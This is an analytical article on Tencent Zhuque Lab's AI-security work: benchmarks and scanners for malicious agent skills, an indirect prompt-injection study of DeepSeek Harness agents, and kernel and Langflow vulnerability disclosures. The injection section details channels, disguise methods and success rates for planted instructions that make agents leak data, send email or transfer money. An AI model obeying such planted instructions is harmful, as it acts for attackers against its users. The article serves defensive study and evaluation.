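Scanners differ in which skills they flag as dangerous. In May 2026 OpenClaw published the results of three scanning methods on 67,453 ClawHub skills. Of the skills that drew a warning, 81.9% drew it from only one of the three methods. Tencent Zhuque Lab cites this inconsistency as a reason for SkillTrustBench, the benchmark it released in June with Baoyuan Wu's research group at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen.

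The benchmark tests whether a scanner can catch malicious skills, tell them apart from merely suspicious ones, and leave harmless ones alone. The team began with 62,652 real skills, cleaned and sampled them, inserted attacks, and finished with 5,520 cases in nine categories, including one for insecure code by well-meaning developers. *SkillTester* (Wang, Wang and Xu, 2026) had already presented a way to score the usefulness and security of skills in March, although the lab advertises its own benchmark as the first for skill security.

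Yang, Ying and colleagues counted 2,783 synthetic malicious skills in the benchmark and 37 samples from the wild. Only two of those 37 remained after they removed duplicates. A scanner could therefore do well on the benchmark and still miss malicious skills written by real attackers.

The public scores come from a fixed subset of 556 cases: 285 malicious, 105 suspicious and 166 normal. According to Tencent Zhuque Lab's *SkillTrustBench Leaderboard*, the scoring merges malicious and suspicious skills into one group of 390 risky ones. The scores therefore don't measure whether a scanner can tell malicious skills from suspicious ones, which is one of the three abilities the lab set out to measure.

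In the lab's technical report, Yang and colleagues give the results of AI-Infra-Guard with nine different models. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

| Model | Risky skills caught (of 390) | Harmless skills flagged (of 166) | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 389 | 11 | 12 |
| GLM 5.1 | 389 | 12 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 376 | 2 | 16 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 377 | 4 | 17 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 375 | 5 | 20 |
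| Hy3 Preview | 373 | 5 | 22 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 370 | 9 | 29 |
| Mimo v2.5 | 370 | 11 | 31 |
| GPT-5.5 | 386 | 31 | 35 |

Claude Opus 4.6 beat GLM 5.1 by one false alarm, and five errors separate first place from fourth. A second run could easily change that order. When Yang, Ying and colleagues ran AI-Infra-Guard three times on their own sample of SkillTrustBench, using the model Qwen3.6, it changed its verdict on 22.1% of the skills. Its F1, a score that combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, had a standard deviation of 0.008, which is larger than the 0.007 gap between first and fourth place in the lab's results. Other models may be steadier than Qwen3.6, but the lab doesn't report how much its scores vary between runs.

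The larger differences are more reliable. GPT-5.5 flagged 31 of the 166 harmless skills and Gemini 3.5 Flash flagged two, a gap too wide to attribute to chance. The 95% interval for the false-positive rate runs from about 13% to 25% for GPT-5.5 and stays below 5% for Gemini. But Gemini missed 14 risky skills and GPT-5.5 missed only four, so the better choice depends on whether a missed attack or a false alarm does more harm.

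The published results also contain an error. In August 2026 the leaderboard's only entry was DeepSeek v4 Flash, and its four scores were exactly those the technical report gives to Claude Opus 4.6. The row was most likely mislabelled. This could mislead someone choosing a model, because the lab recommends DeepSeek v4 Flash for low-cost scanning. The leaderboard scores imply that it missed one risky skill, but the report's figures show that it missed 15.

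### An independent test of the scanner

Yang, Ying and colleagues, most of them at the University of Utah, tested AI-Infra-Guard and five other scanners on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills from seven datasets. AI-Infra-Guard gives a safety score but no final verdict, so they counted a skill as blocked if it scored 60 or less out of 100. Two of the datasets, MalWild and part of MalSkillBench, consist of skills from public marketplaces.

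| AI-Infra-Guard's result | Qwen3.6 | DeepSeek v4 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, SkillTrustBench sample | 91.2% | 93.3% | 94.0% |
| Recall, MalSkillBench (real skills) | 83.8% | 79.1% | 93.2% |
| Recall, MalWild (real skills) | 72.6% | 9.5% | 47.4% |
| Recall, all seven datasets | 87.5% | 79.8% | 86.1% |
| False-positive rate, all seven datasets | 13.6% | 7.3% | 8.5% |

The scanner did well on the lab's benchmark and much worse on MalWild, where it caught 9 of 95 malicious skills with DeepSeek v4 Flash. Its verdicts there were also unstable, changing between runs for 64.3% of the skills with Qwen3.6. The researchers tested version 4.1.14, and later versions may be better, but the results clearly depend heavily on the test set. *MalSkillBench* (2026) reports the same for scanners in general. Recall shifted by up to 66 points when scanners were scored only on the benchmark's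 real-world samples, most of which came from one cryptocurrency-theft campaign.

In 324 of the 412 cases it missed, AI-Infra-Guard had detected the malicious content and then dismissed it on review. Sometimes it dismissed the content because the package contained no executable code, even though a written instruction is enough to make an agent act. In another case, it found instructions to bias company valuations but classed them as a compliance issue. Making the review dismiss fewer findings would probably bring back some false positives.

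Skill Vetter, a free skill that guides an ordinary coding agent through an audit, did better. Its best F1 across the seven datasets was 0.943, compared with 0.898 for AI-Infra-Guard. It had also come first in the lab's own comparison of scanners, which included tools from Cisco and NVIDIA but not AI-Infra-Guard.

These error rates matter because ClawHub now uses AI-Infra-Guard. Yang, Ying and colleagues collected its reports on 83,473 ClawHub skills and found that 28.0% had at least one finding rated high or above. If 41 of every 10,000 skills are malicious, in line with the seven-registry count, and the scanner performs as it did with GPT-5.4, it would catch about 35 of the 41 and block about 850 harmless skills. About 24 of every 25 blocked skills would therefore be harmless. Harmless marketplace skills may be easier to judge than those in the test sets, but the false-positive rate would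 have to be much lower for most blocked skills to be malicious.

### DeepSeek Harness

After earlier work scanning components, the lab attacked a working agent in its August 2026 study. The agent ran on DeepSeek Harness, DeepSeek's open-source framework for building agents, which is still labelled a developer preview. In each run, the lab gave the agent a harmless job, such as summarising a web page, and planted an instruction in the material it had to read. This tests indirect prompt injection more realistically than AI-Infra-Guard's older test, which puts the "document" in the user's own message.

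Tencent Zhuque Lab's *A.I.G Red Team's DeepSeek Harness test* describes 16 channels for the planted instruction, including web pages, emails, spreadsheets and skills. Each came in two formats, as plain text or inside a real file that the software had to parse. There were 35 attack goals and 13 methods, one of which stated the instruction plainly while the other 12 disguised it. The lab ran every combination:

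$$13 \times 16 \times 2 \times 35 = 14{,}560$$

All the runs used one model, DeepSeek v4 Flash. The tools for sending email, running commands or transferring money were simulations that only recorded what the agent tried to do. Fixed rules and a language model were each used to judge every run. The attacker fully succeeded in 5.6% of runs according to the rules and 5.3% according to the judging model.

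That average combines two very different results. For 32 of the goals, the agent had to take a sensitive action with the right details. The other three only required it to output a particular phrase. Each goal had 416 runs, so the model judge's percentages convert to approximate counts:

| Type of goal | Runs | Success rate | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output a phrase (3 goals) | 1,248 | 35.7% | 446 |
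| Take an action (32 goals) | 13,312 | 2.5% | 333 |
| All 35 goals | 14,560 | 5.3% | 779 |

Three phrases account for 57% of the successes. The lab rightly says that the two types need separate statistics, but it combines them in the success rates it highlights for particular methods and channels. For someone worried about an agent leaking files, the most relevant figure is the 2.5% success rate, or one attempt in 40. An attacker who can plant text in many places can still succeed at that rate.

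Disguising the instruction did not help on average. The plain instruction succeeded in about 5.6% of runs according to the model judge, slightly above the average for all 13 methods. A method that forges the status of the agent's task did best, at 17.0% in text and 15.5% in files. Two others, which alter the wording or formatting, reached about 9%. The lab gives separate figures for six methods, including the plain one. The overall average implies that the other seven succeeded about 3% of the time, so most disguises probably made the instruction less effective.

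Success also depended on the channel used for the attack. Judged by the rules, instructions in hidden characters never succeeded in text but succeeded in 25.5% of runs with files. Attacks through skills succeeded in 14.3% and 16.0% of runs in the two formats, compared with about 5% for web pages. Attacks through chat messages worked better as text. These results support the lab's conclusion that testers need to use real files as well as pasted text.

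The model's resistance is harder to judge. In 21.6% of runs, according to the rules, the planted text reached the model but the attack had no identifiable effect. The lab doesn't separate the other failures into refusals and runs where the text never reached the model. If the text never arrived in many of those runs, the success rate among instructions the model read would be well above 5%.

The lab also ran the tests without extra protections, although the framework includes controls that can block a tool call or require approval. It tested no other model or framework, so the results can't show whether DeepSeek's software is more vulnerable than its rivals. Two illustrations in the article show an agent deleting a company's files and emailing out a contact list, which might happen with real permissions but didn't happen in the test.

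DeepSeek does not appear to have replied publicly, and Tencent Zhuque Lab had listed no follow-up on its English site by mid-November. A separate critical flaw in DeepSeek Harness made news on 25 August. According to 凤凰网's *突发！DeepSeek Harness被曝存在极危漏洞* (2026), the Chinese security company QiAnXin disclosed that an attacker could forge part of a web request to get past a check on an exposed management interface. The attacker could then register a fake model provider and use it to run commands through the agent's tools, without tricking the real model.

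## What software flaws has the lab disclosed, and what is its place in Chinese AI security?

Tencent Zhuque Lab also looks for accidental flaws in widely used software and reports them to the maintainers. In April 2026 it announced that it had found 33 zero-days, 17 of them critical or high-risk. Eighteen of the 33 were in OpenClaw and the rest in projects including the Linux kernel and Langflow, a tool for building agents.

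Tencent Zhuque Lab's *Discovering 33 zero-day vulnerabilities* attributes the discoveries to an automated system, called "Blue Team Bot" in the machine-translated page, in which several AI agents search for flaws and test them. The lab started building it in 2023. The lab argues that AI is making flaws easy to find, so the scarce skills are now choosing targets and checking results. It chose OpenClaw because many companies had built it into their products, and Linux because so much other software depends on it.

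The lab doesn't list the 33 flaws and identifies only four by number. It writes in one passage that all 33 have entered "the public disclosure or remediation process", and in another that the maintainers have confirmed and acknowledged every one. Both could be true if some acknowledgements were private, but outsiders can check only the flaws with a public record.

### OpenClaw and Langflow

OpenClaw lets an operator mark certain programs as safe for an agent to run. One of these is jq, which filters structured data. Servers often keep passwords and access keys in *environment variables*, settings that programs can read. jq can read these variables in two ways, and OpenClaw's filter blocked only one, so a command that the operator had approved could reveal the keys. OpenClaw's maintainers fixed this in version 2026.3.28 and thanked nicky-cc of Zhuque Lab, according to OSV's *GHSA-jccr-rrw2-vc8h*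 (2026).

OSV rates the flaw's severity at 7.7, which is high. Tenable's *CVE-2026-41368* (2026) lists the same flaw under a later number. It gives a score of 6.5 on the same scale, which is medium, but still labels the flaw "high" overall. The two scores differ only on whether the harm spreads beyond the flawed component. The lab's count of 17 critical or high-risk flaws may therefore depend partly on who scored them.

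Boy-hack, also of Zhuque Lab, received credit for finding another flaw in OpenClaw. OpenClaw had a list of environment variables that untrusted input must not set, but the list left out several that control build tools, and an attacker could use those to run commands. The source, CraftedSignal (2024), must have the wrong date, because the fix is in version 2026.4.8.

Both flaws were gaps in a blocklist. This fits the lab's explanation that it found the 18 OpenClaw flaws by investigating one type of protection rather than running 18 separate scans. That is a sensible way to search, but it means the 18 flaws may come from a few underlying weaknesses.

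The Langflow flaw has more to do with AI. Langflow's assistant uses a language model to write Python code for new components. The validation step ran this code on the server, so anyone who could use the assistant and influence the model's output could run their own code there. NVD's *CVE-2026-33873* lists version 1.9.0 as the fix. The advisory, which GCVE's *GHSA-V8HW-MH8C-JXFC* (2026) reproduces, rates the flaw critical and credits kexinoh of Zhuque Lab with finding it.

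The danger depends on where Langflow runs. On a developer's own computer, the developer may be the only person who can reach the assistant. On a shared or internet-facing server, other users could attack the assistant, and Langflow's default automatic login may let more of them in.

The advisory recommended that Langflow stop running code during validation. But Rapid7's CVE-2026-9196 describes almost the same flaw in versions up to 1.10.3, which came out after the fix in version 1.9.0. Either that fix was incomplete or a later change reintroduced the problem.

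### Bluetooth flaws in Linux

The two Bluetooth flaws are *use-after-free* errors, in which a program frees a piece of memory and then keeps using it. An attacker who can control what goes into that memory next may be able to crash the computer or, in some cases, take control of it. In CVE-2025-39981, one part of the kernel could delete the record of a Bluetooth command while another part was still processing it, for example when someone switched the device off. In CVE-2025-39982, the kernel could delete a connection that was still waiting to open.

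The lab is clearly credited with reporting only one of the two flaws. The fix for CVE-2025-39982, which the Chinese Linux version openEuler adopted, lists "Junvyyang, Tencent Zhuque Lab" as the reporter (openEuler's *[PATCH OLK-6.6 0/1] CVE-2025-39982*). For the other flaw, openEuler's *[PATCH OLK-6.6 0/4] fixup CVE-2025-39981* lists only Cen Zhang, with a private email address. Zhang also tested the fix and reported two similar bugs on the Linux kernel mailing list in September 2025. The crash reports for the two CVEs come from build directories with the same distinctive name, so Zhang may have been working with the lab, but the kernel record doesn't confirm this.

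Public records support the lab's credit for three of the four flaws it identifies. They don't show how much of the work the automated system did, because the maintainers thanked people without mentioning their tools. The Bluetooth flaws also date from 2025, so the 33 finds did not all come from one burst of work in spring 2026.

### The XBOW benchmark

The lab reports that its system solved 102 of the 104 challenges in a benchmark from the security company XBOW. Each challenge is a small web application with a deliberate flaw. The system has to exploit the flaw and retrieve hidden text, which makes success easy to verify.

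The benchmark measures skill at breaking into small applications with familiar kinds of flaw, not the ability to find an unknown flaw in something as large as the Linux kernel. It is also a poor measure of false alarms, because every application in it has a flaw. XBOW made the challenges public in 2024, so the models may have seen solutions during training.

The lab says its system beat Shannon, a popular open-source tool, but doesn't give Shannon's score. Shannon's developers report that it solved 100 of 104 challenges (96.15%) with access to the applications' source code, so the lab's lead is two challenges. The lab doesn't say whether its system had the source code or how many attempts it got. It also claims the system exceeds "traditional manual black-box testing" in basic coverage, but gives no figure for human testers.

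### Corvus AI and two older Linux flaws

The lab credits its later kernel work to another system, Corvus AI, but hasn't explained how it relates to the earlier one. The lab and the TencentOS Security Team, which is named after Tencent's version of Linux, developed Corvus AI, but it is unclear whether they are separate groups. Tencent Zhuque Lab's *SCTPhantom* (2026) describes a group of agents that split a research plan into small tasks, build and start test kernels, and record both failed and successful experiments.

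SCTPhantom (CVE-2026-64564) is a flaw in how Linux handles SCTP, a network protocol that lets one connection use several paths. One computer can ask the other to drop a path. Linux checked such a request against the message's source address, but then relied on a path chosen using a different address inside the message. It could therefore delete a path that it was about to use. A change in December 2007 introduced the mistake.

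The lab identified the flaw on 12 July 2026 and sent the kernel's developers a report and a tested patch the same day. The fix entered the Linux networking code on 24 July, and the lab published its findings on 6 August. In tests, the lab had gained full control of machines running Debian 13, Ubuntu 24.04 and other systems. In a separate test, six of eight attempts broke out of a *container*, an isolated compartment for running programs. The news site The Hacker News noted that exposure is limited because an attacker must already be able to run programs on the machine, and SCTP must be available there.

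Vghost (CVE-2026-74580) is in vhost, the part of Linux that speeds up networking for virtual machines. To save time, vhost remembers which areas of memory it has already checked. It didn't clear that record when a program changed an area's address or size, so it could read and write outside the permitted area. According to The Hacker News' *AI-Found Linux Kernel Flaw Gives Local Users Root* (2026), the lab used the flaw to take full control of five Linux distributions. Any local user could do this on four of them, but on Ubuntu only members of a particular group could. In one setup, a virtual machine could also attack the computer hosting it. There was no public sign that attackers had exploited the flaw.

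The Hacker News says the flaw was about nine years old, because Linux gained the faulty record in 2017. But it also reports that a 2020 change removed a check that would have caught the problem. If so, the complete flaw was probably closer to six years old.

It is hard to tell how much Corvus AI did by itself. Zhang (2026) writes in *CVE-2026-64564*, the public announcement of SCTPhantom, that Corvus AI "assisted with source analysis, reproduction, exploit development, and cross-platform validation". The lab's longer account starts with a research plan that set out which parts of the protocol to examine, but the lab does not say who wrote the plan. For Vghost, however, Tencent Zhuque Lab says that Corvus AI found the bug. The SCTPhantom evidence fits skilled researchers directing AI agents better than it fits a machine working alone.

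The flaws are well established. The kernel's developers accepted a fix for each, and the Linux project published its own record of Vghost, the CVE Program's *CVE-2026-74580* (2026), on 21 August, seven weeks before the lab published its full account.

### Other credits, and flaws in Tencent's own software

The lab says in its profile that it has helped NVIDIA, Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, fix "numerous high-risk vulnerabilities" and has received public thanks. The profile doesn't name a flaw or advisory for any of the four, so this claim is much harder to check than the credits from OpenClaw, Langflow and Linux.

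Outsiders have found flaws in Tencent's own AI software. Trend Micro, a Japanese security company, runs ÆSIR, a project in which AI agents look for possible flaws and people confirm them. Trend Micro's *Introducing ÆSIR* lists 21 flaws found since mid-2025, though two CVE numbers appear twice. Ten are in Tencent projects, including four in software for its Hunyuan models, which generate images, video and 3D objects, and two in its face-recognition project TFace.

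All ten flaws have the same cause, *unsafe deserialization*. The software loads saved data, such as a model file, in a format that can also carry commands, and doesn't check it properly first. A malicious file could run an attacker's code. The lab and its co-authors had warned about malicious model files in the AI threat matrix in 2020. Five years later, these Tencent projects still loaded data unsafely, though there is no evidence that Zhuque Lab was responsible for auditing them.

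Trend Micro argues that flaws like these are more urgent than prompt injection, because they work every time and the attacker doesn't need to understand the model. The two problems can overlap, as in the Langflow case, where the attacker first influences what a model writes and an ordinary programming mistake then causes the software to run that text as code.

### China's rules on reporting flaws

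Chinese law limits what Tencent's researchers can do with a newly discovered flaw. In July 2021 the industry ministry (MIIT), the internet regulator and the police ministry issued the *Provisions on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities*, which took effect that September. The Provisions set different duties for companies that make products and people who look for flaws.

A company that learns of a flaw in its product must assess it, arrange a fix and report it to MIIT within two days. If the flaw is in another supplier's component, the company must also tell that supplier. The provisions encourage independent researchers to report flaws to the state but don't require it. Researchers normally may not publish details before a fix is available, and they may not exaggerate the danger or distribute tools made for harmful attacks. They also may not give unpublished details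 to foreign organisations or individuals, except the product's maker.

The official purpose is to reduce security risks by bringing order to how flaws are discovered, reported, repaired and published. This reasoning has some merit, because a deadline puts pressure on slow companies and early publication can help criminals.

Critics mainly object that the state learns about flaws before they are fixed and could use them for spying. Microsoft suggested in its 2022 *Digital Defense Report* that the rules had probably contributed to greater use of zero-days by Chinese state hackers. In *Sleight of Hand* (2023), a report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how flaws that companies report to MIIT can reach bodies linked to China's Ministry of State Security. Their evidence establishes this route, but it is harder to show that spies used any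 particular flaw a company had reported.

Companies have reason to report flaws to MIIT even when it is unclear whether they must. In late 2021 an Alibaba Cloud engineer found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging program, and reported it to the program's maintainers at the American Apache Software Foundation. MIIT then suspended a security partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry.

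Little is known about how the rules affect Zhuque Lab. Its reports to the maintainers of OpenClaw, Langflow and Linux appear to fit the exception for reports to a product's maker. But Tencent distributes its own version of Linux, so a kernel flaw is arguably a flaw in a Tencent product, which Tencent would have to report to MIIT within two days. For SCTPhantom, that deadline would have fallen around 14 July, ten days before the fix entered the Linux networking code. The lab's timeline includes no report to MIIT, but a company could file one without announcing it.

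The rule against attack tools might also apply to the lab's working demonstrations of Vghost, which it released on 12 October, ten weeks after the fix. However, the rule covers tools made specifically for activities that endanger network security, so research demonstrations may fall outside it.

### Reports, standards and public testing

Zhuque Lab has also contributed to Tencent's work on AI policy. In early 2024 it co-authored a report on the security and ethics of large models from Tencent Research Institute, the company's policy research group. ChinAI Newsletter's *Tencent Research Institute releases Large Model Security & Ethics Report* (2024) lists the other co-authors as a Tsinghua University school, a Zhejiang University lab and the team behind Hunyuan. The newsletter doesn't specify which parts Zhuque Lab wrote.

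Standards can have more direct influence because they specify what companies should test. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published basic security requirements for generative AI services in 2024. Zhuque Lab's profile lists no work for TC260 or on industry standards. The lab may still have contributed under Tencent's name, since Chinese standards usually credit companies rather than individual teams.

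Other Chinese organisations have taken on different parts of AI security:

- Ant Group, the financial technology company, wrote a method for testing the security of large language models, which the World Digital Technology Academy published as a standard in 2024.
- 360, a security company, reported nearly 40 vulnerabilities in software related to large models in 2024.
- Alibaba Cloud worked with CAICT, a research institute under MIIT, on a 2024 report about large-model security.
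- Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a framework for managing the risks of the most advanced AI with the consultancy Concordia AI in 2025.

Zhuque Lab most closely resembles 360, because both look for flaws in the software that runs AI models. Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework covers broader dangers, including help with biological weapons and loss of human control over AI. Zhuque Lab's main public work is on attacks that a company's security team might face now.

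The state and companies also cooperate through public testing. In a national test in 2025, outside researchers attacked Chinese AI products and found 281 vulnerabilities, of which 177 (63%) were specific to large models. The test gave companies a chance to fix their products and let the state see weaknesses across competing products, which no single company could easily do. The work would have suited Zhuque Lab, but it is not publicly known whether the lab took part or whether any testers used AI-Infra-Guard.
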